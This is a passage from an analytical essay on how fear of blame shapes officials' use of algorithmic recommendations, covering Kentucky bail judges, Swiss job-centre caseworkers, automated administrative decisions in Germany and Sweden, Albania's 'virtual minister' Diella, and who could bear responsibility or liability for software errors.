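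The Kentucky data show that judges responded to the recommendation, but Albright did not measure how much blame they expected. She infers that blame mattered because a purely informational explanation predicts no change in their decisions. But other explanations also predict a change. Judges may have thought they had a duty to follow the legislature's wishes, changed their minds about how much risk is acceptable, or found it easier to agree than to give even a two-word reason for disagreeing.

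Fear of blame does not easily explain the 15-point rise among defendants with no points. The judge in the invented example above would already release someone with a 5 percent risk, so cover would make no difference. For cover to explain the rise, many Kentucky judges must have feared blame so much that they demanded money even from people with almost no chance of causing trouble. That is possible, since a third of this group did not get lenient bail before the law. But a sense of duty to the legislature would explain the rise just as well.

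Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch tested the blame explanation more directly in an experiment reported in *Managerial advice-taking*. They asked 143 business managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland to forecast sales of walking frames. Each manager got a deliberately poor forecast from either a marketing expert or an AI system and could adjust it. Managers who missed the true figure by more than 10 percent had to write a justification, but some were exempt if they left the advice unchanged.

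Managers with a human adviser adjusted the forecast by 5.1 percent on average when they had to answer for any large error, but by only 2.8 percent when they could avoid this by accepting the advice. Their forecasts also seem to have been slightly worse when they had this option, though the evidence for that is weak. With an AI adviser, the option made no clear difference to the average adjustment, except that managers who felt at ease dealing with such systems changed its advice less when they had it. The groups were small, with only 23 managers in one of them, so the contrast between human and AI advisers is uncertain.

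If the contrast is real, it suggests that judges' protection from blame in Kentucky came from the legislators who had endorsed the recommendation, not from the checklist. That would also help reconcile Albright's explanation with the finding that observers blame judges no less when they follow an algorithm's advice. Judges may also expect protection that the public would not give them, and that expectation would be enough to change their decisions.

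Whatever the judges' motive, greater leniency was not necessarily an improvement. Albright measured how often judges followed the legislature's wishes, not whether they became better at telling dangerous defendants from harmless ones. The cutoff was a policy choice, and she calculates that one matching the judges' existing practice would have recommended leniency only for scores below 4. If the legislature had chosen a very low cutoff, the same desire for protection from blame might have led judges to jail more people.

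Kentucky's reforms also seem to have had little to no effect on incarceration rates, according to a 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society. This doesn't contradict Albright, because some defendants can afford bail, so judges can demand money less often without greatly reducing the number of people in jail. The reforms' effects may not have lasted either. An evaluation by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that Kentucky judges' use of risk assessment rose sharply at first, then fell just as sharply as official support for it waned, which is what one would expect if judges were relying on officials to share the blame.

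### Judges before an election

An election should make judges more afraid of blame without giving them any new information about defendants. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) used elections to test whether public scrutiny helps judges use an algorithm well. They compared 17 judges who faced competitive partisan elections in 2017 with 38 judges in the same court system who did not. The algorithm recommended detention in a fifth of the 38,953 bail hearings in the sample, and judges released two-thirds of those defendants.

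Just before the election, judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow the algorithm when it recommended detention. Shortly afterwards, their decisions returned to normal. They seem to have been avoiding releases that an opponent could use against them. If they had learned during the campaign that the algorithm was right about these defendants, they would probably have kept following it as often after the election.

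Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found little change in misconduct under this kind of scrutiny, even though most judges do worse than an algorithm when they override it. They concluded that such scrutiny does not make judges use algorithms more effectively.

That conclusion is a little strong, because a real benefit could be hard to see in these data. Suppose the election led judges to detain 10 more of every 100 defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining. Such defendants make up a fifth of cases, so judges would detain only 2 more of every 100 defendants overall. If a third of those extra detainees would have committed misconduct, the overall misconduct rate would fall by about 0.7 percentage points, which ordinary variation could easily hide. So the judges may have prevented some crimes. But even in this example, two-thirds of the extra detainees would not have committed misconduct, and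 they would have been free if their hearings had come a few months later.

Judges also become harsher before elections when they have no algorithm to follow. Prison Legal News' *Elected Judges More Punitive Just Before Elections* describes an analysis of 22,095 sentences from the 1990s, in which defendants got 12 to 16 months longer when their judge was about to face election. The algorithm may therefore have helped judges choose whom to treat harshly, but it probably did not make them want to be harsh.

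The extra harshness can fall unequally. *Racial Bias in Criminal Appeals* (2021) reports that appeal justices nearing reappointment or re-election were 28 to 29 percent less likely to vote for Black defendants, with no similar change for white or Hispanic defendants. The effect was larger when a justice appointed by a Democratic governor needed reappointment by a Republican one, which suggests that the justices were considering what that governor wanted.

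A recommendation may not protect judges from blame equally in every case. In a summary of her paper *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) notes that Kentucky judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Judges may have expected more criticism if a Black defendant reoffended, or they may have been prejudiced themselves. Either way, the recommendations helped least for the defendants judges were already treating more harshly.

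### How judges use the scores

Judges openly describe their fear of blame. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts, nearly half of the judges there who handled pretrial hearings. One said the worst nightmare was to let someone out on a lower bond and see them hurt somebody. Judges in a southern county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision that might put them in it the next day. None of them had a similar rule against jailing harmless people, and Esthappan found no comparable public process for holding them to account for it.

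The judges used risk scores as a defence when it suited them. One, whom Esthappan calls Hall, admitted sometimes using a score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want". If the victim wanted the defendant locked up, Hall would explain that the score and the law guided the decision. When a score was politically inconvenient, judges would begin with "despite" the score and give a brief moral assessment of the case. Esthappan concludes that judges take a political risk when they release someone against a score, but not when they detain someone against one.

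Judges who used the scores selectively in this way could still find them useful. One considered the score more accurate than a judge's gut feeling, at least for defendants who were going to be released without paying. Some relied on it because they were short of time, and others overrode it because it left out something important, such as a high-capacity gun magazine. A judge can have a good reason for a decision and still mention the score because it will sound better in the newspaper. The interviews can't show how often the wish to avoid blame changed judges' decisions rather than only their explanations.

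One judge, whom Esthappan calls Thomas, described fear of blame leading to better work. Thomas prepared carefully for hearings because the prosecutor might leave something out. Thomas claimed not to care what the public thought of the decisions, but added, "I do care if they think I'm not paying attention." This is close to the process accountability that Lerner and Tetlock recommended, because Thomas expected criticism for careless preparation and could avoid it by reading the file.

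Judges sometimes ignore tools that might shield them from blame. Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a tool meant to help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison. Judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and some didn't know it existed. After years of protest, the state had stopped showing judges the risk scores, so the tool mostly suggested that they order a further report on the defendant. A judge could hardly defend an unpopular sentence by pointing to such a suggestion. But most of the judges said they ignored the tool because it gave them no useful information.

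### Easy cases in a Swiss job centre

A recommendation can protect an official by making someone else partly responsible for the choice. A prediction without a recommendation may instead expose the official to blame, because a supervisor can use it to see how well a case should have gone. Arni and Körtner think this happened in the Swiss canton of Fribourg (*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, 2026).

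Caseworkers there help unemployed people find jobs and check that they are looking. In a trial between October 2013 and February 2014, an algorithm predicted how long each new job seeker would be out of work, so that those at risk of long unemployment could get help early. The trial included 86 caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers. Caseworkers first gave their own estimate and then saw the algorithm's prediction for a randomly chosen half of their clients.

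The extra effort went to the wrong people. When the algorithm predicted 90 days or less, caseworkers who saw the prediction were about 6 percentage points more likely to hold a second meeting within a month, even though official guidelines called for less frequent meetings with the most employable people, at least one every two months. Clients with long predictions got no extra meetings, and the predictions had little effect on how many applications caseworkers demanded, whom they penalised or whom they sent on training programmes.

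Seeing the prediction changed caseworkers' behaviour. In the half of Arni and Körtner's sample where caseworkers saw no prediction, they did not meet more often with the clients they expected to find work quickly. They would have done so if they were simply cream-skimming, the economists' term for favouring easy clients who make results look good.

Arni and Körtner suggest that it was fear of missing a target. Supervisors regularly discussed results with caseworkers, though usually informally. Without a prediction, a caseworker whose client stayed unemployed for six months could say that the case was difficult. If the computer had predicted two months, the excuse would be less convincing. In their model, the caseworker gets the blame when a client's expected time out of work exceeds a benchmark based on the prediction. The least effort that avoids blame is

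effort = 1 − benchmark ÷ time the caseworker expects without extra effort.

Effort here means the share of the expected time that the caseworker can cut. If the benchmark is 80 days and the caseworker expects 100, an effort of 0.2 is enough. If the caseworker expects 300 days, the required effort is 0.73, and the caseworker may decide that the case is hopeless. If the benchmark is 300 days and the caseworker expects 250, the caseworker risks no blame and has no reason to do more. The model therefore predicts the most extra effort when the algorithm predicts a short spell and the caseworker also expects one, because the target is then strict but within reach.

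The results fit this prediction fairly well. When the algorithm's and the caseworker's estimates were both 90 days or less, seeing the algorithm's estimate made an early second meeting about 13 percentage points more likely. There was no increase when the algorithm's estimate was that short but the caseworker expected between three and six months. However, there was an estimated increase of about 6 points when the caseworker expected more than six months, even though the target should have seemed least attainable then. Some of these groups were small, so that figure may be mostly noise.

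Arni and Körtner did not measure fear of blame either. They assume that supervisors considered the predictions when judging results, and they built their model to explain their existing findings. Confidence could also explain part of the pattern. A caseworker who expects a client to find work soon, and then sees that the computer's prediction matches, may decide that one more meeting will be enough. A new trial could separate the two explanations by hiding the predictions from supervisors in some offices. If caseworkers in those offices still held the extra meetings, fear of missing a public benchmark could not be the reason.

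The extra meetings did some good. Among clients predicted to be unemployed only briefly, the share who had left unemployment for a job within three months was about 7 points higher when the caseworker saw the prediction. Their later earnings were no lower. By 12 months the advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance. But the trial was meant to help people likely to stay unemployed for a long time, and it had no measurable benefit for them.

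The algorithm was also very inaccurate, explaining less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people were out of work, compared with 3.3 percent for the caseworkers' own estimates. So if caseworkers feared missing the benchmark, they feared missing a number that was almost unrelated to how hard a case was. Clients who got a short prediction by luck received an extra meeting that equally needy clients with longer predictions did not.

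### When does blame improve decisions?

Blame can improve a decision when the official is able to make a better one and the people judging the official can recognise it. Thomas could read the file more carefully, and a critic could tell whether Thomas had. The elected judges could also have read more carefully, but voters could not see that. Voters could see when a released defendant committed a murder, and the judges' surest protection against that was to release fewer people.

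Reputational cover can be useful when fear has pushed officials too far in one direction, though it doesn't make them better judges of risk. In the invented example, the judge jails people with a 20 percent risk only because the public punishes one kind of mistake so heavily. A recommendation can correct for this if whoever sets the cutoff has weighed both kinds of mistake. But it also gives the judge less reason to look for cases where it is wrong, as the managers with the poor sales forecast showed.

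Another remedy is to penalize the judge for unnecessary detention as well. Suppose the judge receives a penalty of 1 for each person jailed who would have behaved well if released, and that strict bail always leads to jail. Eight out of ten defendants at this level of risk would have behaved well, so the average penalty for strict bail rises from 1.5 to 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3. The penalty for lenient bail is still 2.0, so the judge now prefers it, even though the blame for a bad release has not changed.

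A court can't know which of the people it jailed would have behaved if released, but it can estimate how many would have, using the method Angelova and colleagues used to compare judges with an algorithm. The court could then question a judge about hundreds of decisions instead of one notorious release. The Swiss trial is a warning against using such estimates carelessly, because an inaccurate benchmark would only give judges another reason to fear blame.

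Courts could also review a random sample of bail orders before anyone knows how the defendants behaved. With no outcome to react to, reviewers would have to ask what the judge had read and why the judge had followed or overridden the score. The sample would include defendants jailed despite low scores, and the judge would have to explain those decisions.

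## Does the need for someone to blame keep humans in these posts?

If an official's judgment rarely improves on the software's, and fear of blame can make it worse, a government could save money by letting the software decide. Most governments still employ the judge, the caseworker and the call screener. One explanation is that somebody has to take the blame when a decision goes wrong, but people who say this could mean any of three things:

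- Sufficient cause: the need for blame would keep a human in the post even if every other reason for having one disappeared.
- Contributing cause: the need for blame makes it more likely that a human stays, alongside other reasons such as the law or the quality of the decisions.
- Justification: officials say that somebody must be responsible, but the post exists for other reasons and would survive without this one.

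These claims lead to different predictions. If the need for someone to blame is a sufficient cause, no government should leave software alone with a decision that can seriously hurt people, however cheap and accurate the software is. One clear exception would refute the claim. If the need is a contributing cause, exceptions are unsurprising, but among decisions with similar laws, costs and error rates, humans should stay longest where a mistake would cause the most anger. Agencies should also add reviewers when they expect more blame. If the need is only a justification, staffing should depend on laws, budgets and job protection, and should not change with the amount of blame.

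All three claims are about the officials who handle individual cases. A benefits program also has a minister or agency head in charge, but that person would have a job with or without the caseworkers.

### Who gains from a responsible person below?

The best argument that blame matters comes from political science. Kent Weaver, an American political scientist, argued in 1986 that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters notice their losses more than their gains. The tactics he listed included passing the decision to somebody else and finding a scapegoat. Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, later described how people at every level of government try to delegate decisions that will attract blame and keep those that will attract praise.

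A minister who thinks this way has a reason to keep caseworkers overseeing the software. If the program wrongly stops a sick woman's benefit, the minister can say that a trained caseworker should have noticed. Taxpayers pay the caseworkers' salaries, so the arrangement can suit the minister even when it is bad value for the public. Detroit's police chief had detectives in this role, and he blamed a wrongful arrest on their sloppy work.

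But politicians can use a formula, as well as a person, to avoid blame. Weaver's later book, *Automatic Government*, describes laws that raise pensions and other payments in line with prices, which can spare legislators a difficult vote every year. Hood also counted strict procedures among the ways to avoid blame. For *Blame Avoidance Strategies and the Use of Algorithms in Public Policy*, Wenzelburger interviewed experts and read documents on the use of the risk score COMPAS in Eau Claire County, Wisconsin. He found that the score appealed to decision-makers partly because it turned a guess about an offender into a statistical risk. It also gave them a way to avoid blame if a decision harmed the public.

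Wenzelburger's findings help to explain why officials welcome software, but not why the county keeps the officials. A judge can use the score as protection from blame while the county uses the judge the same way, but the findings cover only the protection that software offers. Blame avoidance gives politicians a reason to distance themselves from unpopular decisions, but the theory doesn't predict whether they will do so through a caseworker or a computer.

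It is also unclear how well a caseworker protects a minister from blame. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal even though officials had reviewed the claims the model selected. Ministers may get more protection when a mistake is too small for an inquiry. Their staffing decisions also depend on the protection they expect, which may be more than they would get.

### The sin eater

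Taking the blame might become a job in itself. When *The New York Times* asked the business professor Ethan Mollick to name a new job that AI would create, he suggested "sin eater", according to jmason.ie's *The new position of "sin eater"* (2025). In British folklore, a sin eater took on a dead person's sins by eating a meal beside the body. The modern sin eater would take on legal guilt for what a machine did, because the machine can't bear it.

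jmason.ie also collects older versions of the job, such as the "straw director" whom a dodgy company hires to take the blame. The criminologist John Braithwaite used to speak of a company's "Vice President For Going To Jail". These jobs differ from a caseworker's in an important way. A company needs only one such vice-president, however many products it sells. A government that wanted nothing except a sin eater would not hire hundreds of people to read files.

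In the Open University's *Sue me, please*, law graduate Freddie Spindler makes a related argument about private trades. Customers might prefer a human builder to a robot because the human has a name and an address, whereas if a robot's roof leaked, they might have to pursue its suppliers across three continents. Spindler calls this an "accountability dividend". It is smaller in government, because a claimant already knows which agency stopped her payment and the state can afford to compensate her. Spindler's proposed remedy also needs few people, since it borrows from the construction industry, where one person on each site has the ultimate legal duty for safety.

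Political leaders often say that a person must be responsible. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that no algorithm inherits constitutional responsibility. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he added that every decision with public impact must have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be called to answer. Such statements are weak evidence that the need for blame keeps officials in their posts, because leaders would also make them if that need were just a respectable excuse for keeping officials. Rama's requirement could also be met with few officials, since the same person can be named as responsible for a million decisions.

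### Decisions that nobody signs

Since 2017, Germany has let authorities issue some decisions entirely automatically, with no human involved in the individual case. A section of its administrative procedure act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows this only if a legal provision permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion or judgment.

Tax offices work under similar rules. The government of the German state of Baden-Württemberg told the state parliament that software had handled 18 percent of income tax cases from start to finish in 2025. The tax offices used a risk management system to pick out the returns that needed an official's attention, and the government said that no AI was involved. Taxpayers who want an official to look at something unusual can explain it in a special field on the return, which takes the case out of the automatic process.

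The neighbouring state of Hesse has tried to remove the tax return as well. *Steuererklärung ohne eigenes Zutun* (Pappelbaum, 2025) describes a pilot in Kassel in which selected taxpayers received an automatic assessment without filing anything. An association that helps employees with their taxes supported the idea in principle but warned that some people might lose out.

Swedish law is more permissive. Since 2018 its administrative procedure act has listed automated decisions alongside those that officials make alone or together. Cameras record the number plates of cars entering and leaving central Stockholm, and the Transport Agency's computers calculate the congestion tax and charge the owner. The town of Trelleborg has used software to decide some applications for social assistance. For speeding, Swedish law punishes the driver and not the owner, so police staff are needed to identify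 the person in the photograph, rather than to take the blame for a mistaken fine.

A defender of the sufficient-cause claim could reply that these decisions seldom ruin anyone, and that governments automate only where nobody will want someone to blame. A taxpayer who gets a wrong assessment, for example, can object, and the office will usually correct it without any press coverage.

Robodebt and MiDAS are evidence against that reply. Both could devastate a family, and the public did want culprits afterwards, but the need for blame had not been enough to keep a human reviewing each case. Perhaps the managers didn't expect a scandal and would have kept their reviewers if they had. If so, whether humans stay in these posts depends on how managers weigh the blame they expect against the savings, and blame is a contributing cause.

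Michigan later stopped the fully automatic findings, but this is poor evidence of a return to human responsibility, because the program was wrong so often that the agency needed people to get the decisions right.

The German rule also depends on whether a decision involves discretion, not on how much blame a mistake would attract. Permission for a café to put tables on the pavement usually involves discretion, so an official has to decide it, although few people would be angry about a mistake. A tax demand that could bankrupt the café may involve no discretion, in which case software can issue it. But a legal provision also has to permit the automation, so legislators could refuse it for decisions that might embarrass them. Researchers would need to read the debates on those provisions to find out whether legislators do this.

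Austria may soon provide a harder test of whether the need for someone to blame keeps humans in these posts. A ministerial draft from March 2026, published by the Austrian Parliament, would allow fully automated written decisions in administrative penalty cases as well as ordinary administrative ones. A mistaken penalty should provoke more anger than a mistaken permit, because a penalty is an accusation of wrongdoing.

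### Judges whom nobody can sue

The need for someone to blame does not easily explain why American judges keep the final say on bail. They are immune from damages, and other sanctions are rare. A government that wanted someone to punish for a bad release would be unlikely to choose an official with that much protection.

This shows that formal sanctions aren't necessary to keep a human in the post. Blame may still matter, because judges face the press and some face voters. Judges who never face voters, such as federal judges and New Jersey's, are a better test, and their posts look just as secure as those of elected judges. If blame mattered much, one might expect legislatures to try harder to automate the work of judges the public can't vote out, and there is no sign of that. But constitutions protect judges' authority, so legislatures have little freedom to respond to blame either way.

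### Other reasons to keep a human

Humans often stay in these posts most immediately because the law requires it. A court administrator can't replace a bail judge with a formula, however good, if state law says that a judge must make the order. The EU's restriction on solely automated decisions keeps some people in other posts. The history mostly suggests that the law is a separate reason from the need for blame, and that legislators didn't pass these laws to have someone to blame. Judges decided who went to jail centuries before there was any software whose errors they could be blamed for, and France restricted automated judgments of human behaviour as early as 1978.

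The need for discretion explains why humans remain in posts where the rules leave something open, such as whether a missed appointment was excusable. An agency that values discretion should keep people on those cases and automate the rest, roughly as German law provides. Concern for dignity explains why jailing a person seems to need a judge when imposing a charge on a car doesn't. The effect of blame is hard to measure separately from that of dignity, because the decisions that most threaten dignity also tend to cause the most anger.

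If cost determines where humans remain, they should disappear first from simple decisions that agencies make in huge numbers. Income tax and congestion charges fit this pattern. The need for speed can also remove humans. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying he had never heard anyone argue against using AI to intercept incoming missiles, which requires a very fast response, or in favor of letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons. A mistaken interception could kill people and would certainly lead to a search for someone to blame, but a human would be too slow to help.

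Unions and job protection can keep people employed after software takes over part of their work. Germany, for example, appoints many of its tax officials for life. Figures the federal government gave the Bundestag (2025) appear to put staffing in the states' tax administrations at about 107,000 in each year from 2022 to 2024, so the workforce did not visibly shrink while software was deciding some cases alone. The figures don't show why. Officials may have spent the time on complicated returns, or the software may have decided too few cases to affect staffing. Still, the steady staffing suggests that a tax official's job doesn't depend on signing every assessment.

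Habit is the hardest explanation to rule out. An agency that already has caseworkers may add a program to their work without asking whether it still needs them. Axios notes that promising a "human in the loop" assumes humans make better decisions, which isn't always true, and suggests the promise may turn out to be a placeholder. If officials stay because of habit or accuracy, their posts should gradually disappear as software improves and older staff retire. If they stay because someone has to take the blame, better software should make less difference, because even a very accurate program will sometimes hurt someone.

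### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI program called Diella would join his cabinet and make public tenders "100% incorruptible". The program had started that January as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. Albania seemed to be giving a machine a minister's job, one of the most accountable in the state.

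According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the constitution requires every minister to be a natural person, and the president's decree made Prime Minister Rama responsible for the "virtual minister" and its functioning. The Albanian Government's cabinet list mentions Diella only in the prime minister's entry. A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that the program had a real decision-making role.

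Rama wanted software in procurement because he distrusted officials' discretion. In a 2026 speech in Germany, published by the Albanian Government, he described a bureaucracy in which every signature gave somebody a chance to ask for a bribe. "An algorithm has no cousin," he said, adding that nobody can invite it to dinner. On this reasoning, having a human decide each case was part of the problem. Yet he insisted in the same speech that judgment, accountability and responsibility "remain human".

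Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that concerned Diella, and the court refused on October 8, 2026. It held that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, responsibility or accountability, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026). The court's announcement, published in full in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026), says the disputed wording could have a legal effect on the prime minister but did not create new powers or structures.

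The court published its full reasons on November 9. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), it described Diella as a program without legal capacity that processes data in public tenders, not a minister in the legal sense. The rules on who may be a minister therefore didn't apply to Diella, which is largely why the court let the decrees stand. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional.

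Diella still appears in public as a minister. JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026) reports that on November 17 the government used a video of the avatar to present a reform that centralises public purchasing. According to the video, the program has handled more than three million interactions and helped issue over 160,000 documents. Its newest version guides people through e-Albania in ordinary conversation and helps them prepare documents. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) said in August that the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

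Prosecutors are investigating allegations that senior officials at the agency that built Diella rigged tenders, though according to IntelliNews the allegations did not involve Diella's development. If a tender that Diella has checked turns out to be corrupt, investigators will have to look for people who chose the software's data or ignored its warnings.

The Albanian case is only weak evidence that the need for someone to blame keeps humans in these posts. Even a government eager to make a machine a minister had to name a human alongside it, but the constitution is enough to explain that. The human named was also the prime minister, Edi Rama, rather than a junior official who could have taken the blame for him. The communications professor Artan Fuga suggested to DW that Diella protected Rama in another way, by getting the opposition to argue about an avatar instead of the government's legitimacy.

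### How much labour does blame require?

Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year and each full-time official works 1,600 hours. The number of posts it needs is

decisions × hours per decision ÷ 1,600.

A careful review might take ten minutes, while the overloaded official described earlier had 72 seconds for each file. The agency could also let the software decide and name one person who is responsible for the whole program. If each post costs €60,000 a year (an invented figure), the choices look like this:

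| Arrangement | Hours a year | Posts | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute review of every case | 166,667 | about 104 | €6.25 |
| 72-second sign-off on every case | 20,000 | 12.5 | €0.75 |
| One named owner of the program | 1,600 | 1 | €0.06 |

If the agency wants only a person to blame, the named owner is enough. The other 103 posts in the careful arrangement need a different explanation, such as accuracy, a legal duty to review each case or reluctance to dismiss staff. If software decided 18 percent of the cases alone, as it does for income tax in Baden-Württemberg, ten-minute reviews of the rest would still take about 85 posts, and the need for someone to blame would explain very little of that work.

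One could object that it is hard to blame a distant owner convincingly for a particular mistake. When a caseworker's name is on the letter, people can at least imagine that the caseworker might have noticed the mistake. A minister who wants this kind of protection in every case might consider 12.5 posts a small expense. Each official would sign 80,000 decisions a year. With the same error rate and checking time as in the earlier example, about 3,500 of the decisions sent out under that official's name would be wrong. An inquiry that calculated this would soon stop blaming the official, but a claimant with only one letter can't calculate it.

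The need for someone to blame could help explain why an agency keeps a few people to sign cases they can't review, but it can't easily explain why an agency would pay for real reviews. Other explanations also fit the 72-second arrangement. The agency may have inherited 12 caseworkers and a growing number of claims, or a law may require a human signature without saying how long the human must spend on it.

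Giving people reasons takes more labour than giving them someone to blame. If 2 percent of those million decisions led to an objection, and an official needed two hours to hear and answer each one, the agency would need 25 posts, twice as many as it needs to sign every decision at 72 seconds each.

### Evidence that would separate the claims

The automated accusations in Australia and Michigan refute the claim that blame alone keeps a human in each case. It is harder to tell whether blame is a contributing cause or a justification. Avoiding blame is a plausible motive for leaders, and Wenzelburger found this motive among officials who adopted software. But nobody has shown that wanting someone to blame led an agency to keep a reviewer it would otherwise have removed. It is reasonable to guess that blame is a contributing cause for some posts, but probably not for judges, whom the law would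 keep in place anyway.

The most useful evidence would be a change in the amount of blame while everything else stayed the same. Suppose a software error is exposed at one agency, and a similar agency in the next state then adds reviewers even though its own program is as accurate as before. Fear of blame would be a likely reason. Giving those reviewers 72 seconds per file instead of ten minutes would suggest that managers want a signature rather than a check for errors.

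Agencies could also vary who takes the blame without changing the work. One office could keep printing the reviewer's name on each decision, while another printed only the agency head's name. If managers wanted reviewers mainly to take the blame, they should be quicker to cut the posts in the office where reviewers were anonymous. If they wanted the reviews, or just did not want to dismiss anyone, the two offices should keep similar numbers of reviewers.

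A survey experiment could test whether managers keep humans in these posts to have someone to blame. Each manager would plan the staffing for an imaginary program, and the researchers would vary the program's accuracy, the legal requirements, the cost of staff and the likelihood of bad publicity. If managers added more reviewers when bad publicity was likely, even when told that the reviewers would catch no extra errors, that would suggest they wanted a scapegoat, whether or not they admitted it.

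Internal documents would help show why agencies keep existing posts, particularly documents that managers wrote before anything went wrong. After a scandal, every agency has a reason to talk about responsibility. In an ordinary budget request, a manager has to explain what would happen if the government cut the reviewers. There might be more errors, a breach of the law, a strike, or a minister with nobody else to blame.

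## Could someone other than the signing official bear the responsibility?

Suppose a woman receives €900 a month in benefits. Software that the agency bought from a company confuses her with another woman of the same name who has just started a job, and recommends stopping the payments. A caseworker who has 72 seconds to review the file approves the recommendation. The agency takes three months to correct the mistake, and by then it owes the woman €2,700 and she has paid €300 in late-rent fees.

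The caseworker signed the decision but doesn't know why the software confused the two women, can't repair it and couldn't afford to compensate everyone it harms. Other people or organisations could explain the error, repair the software or pay compensation. The agency owes the woman her missed payments in any case, so the last column below covers only the €300 and any other harm.

| Arrangement | Who explains | Who risks a sanction | Who pays |
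|---|---|---|---|
| Minister answers for the department | The minister, to parliament | The minister | The state, if it chooses to |
| Named senior owner of the system | The owner | The owner | Nobody, unless another rule requires it |
| Strict liability of the state | Possibly nobody | Nobody personally | The state |
| Liability of the vendor | The vendor, if a court orders it to disclose evidence | The vendor, financially | The vendor, for some kinds of harm |
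| Public justification before use | Agency leaders, in advance | Agency leaders, who may be refused permission | Nobody, unless another rule requires it |

### Ministers and named owners

In a parliamentary system, a minister answers to parliament for the whole department, including decisions the minister never saw. Schmitz and Bryson think a bureaucracy gets its democratic legitimacy from chains of responsibility that end with elected politicians. They draw on the sociologist Max Weber, whose ideal official carries out a superior's order as if he or she agreed with it. Blaming such an official for the order would be odd.

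If a member of parliament asked about the woman's case, the minister would have to find out what had gone wrong and could order the agency to fix it. But a department that pays millions of people makes too many mistakes for parliament to discuss each one. The main sanction is also resignation, and no minister will resign over one woman's €900 a month, so the minister will usually suffer nothing. If the same fault harms thousands of people, an inquiry may take so long that voters have already replaced the government, as happened with Robodebt.

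A senior civil servant can be closer to the software. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes an assistant deputy minister (a civil servant, not a politician) responsible for each automated system a federal programme uses, unless the head of the department names someone else. Before launch, whoever is responsible must have the data and the model tested, train the staff and consult the department's lawyers. After launch, they must monitor the results and tell people how to challenge a decision. For higher-impact systems, people who are denied a benefit must also get a plain-language explanation.

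These duties cover what went wrong in the woman's case. Her agency's owner would have to say whether anyone had tested the software on people who share a name, and why monitoring had missed the fault. An owner who neglected these duties could face any measure that the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, considers appropriate and Canada's financial administration law allows. The directive doesn't provide for compensation.

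An impact assessment, which the owner also completes, determines how strict the rules are. A wrongly stopped benefit might count as level II, if its effects are probably short and reversible, or as level III, if they continue and are difficult to reverse. At level II, software may decide alone and the owner needs no approval from above, whereas level III requires a human to make the final decision and the head of the department to approve the system. The owner therefore has a reason to choose level II, even though a tenant who loses her flat after three missed payments may never get it back.

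Publication makes this harder to hide. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments must publish the assessment before they launch a system. The Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* went further and proposed that the assistant deputy minister sign a report confirming compliance. Such a signature would mean more than the caseworker's, because the owner has months to check one system and the authority to delay it.

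### When the state pays

Strict liability means that someone must pay for a harm even if nobody was at fault. In 1895, France's highest administrative court held the state liable to a worker injured by a metal splinter in a state arsenal, although no one had been careless. Under a similar rule, the woman would only have to show that the agency wrongly stopped her benefit and that this cost her €300.

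This is probably the best arrangement for getting her the money quickly, but the agency could pay her without explaining anything or repairing the software. Whether it has a financial reason to do the repair depends on the details. Suppose the fault harms 1,000 people a year, costs each of them €300 and would cost €200,000 to fix. If the agency compensates all of them from its own budget, it pays

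1,000 × €300 = €300,000 a year,

so the repair pays for itself within a year. If only a fifth of them claim, the agency pays €60,000 a year, and a manager who thinks only about this year's budget will leave the fault alone. If the finance ministry pays, the agency saves nothing by fixing it.

A government could deal with the last two problems by paying people automatically from the agency's budget whenever the agency reverses a decision. But the agency would then have a reason to admit fewer mistakes, so an outside auditor would need to look for errors. The agency might also cover the payments by cutting services for other claimants. Strict liability therefore works better for compensating people than for disciplining managers.

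### When the vendor pays

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software developers, including developers of AI systems, as manufacturers and makes them liable without fault for the harm their defective software causes, whether a customer installs it or uses it online. In New Jersey, June Rodgers lost her case largely because the court regarded a risk formula as information, not a product. The directive also excludes information, but a program that calculates a risk score should count as software.

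The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, so they don't cover older programs. Member states must also pass their own laws to carry out the directive. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on December 4 that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

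Even if the program were new, the vendor would probably not be liable for the woman's €300. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, but neither purely economic loss nor discrimination triggers liability by itself. If three months without money made her seriously depressed and a doctor certified it, she could claim for personal injury, including any income she lost through the illness. She would still have to connect the illness to a defect in the software.

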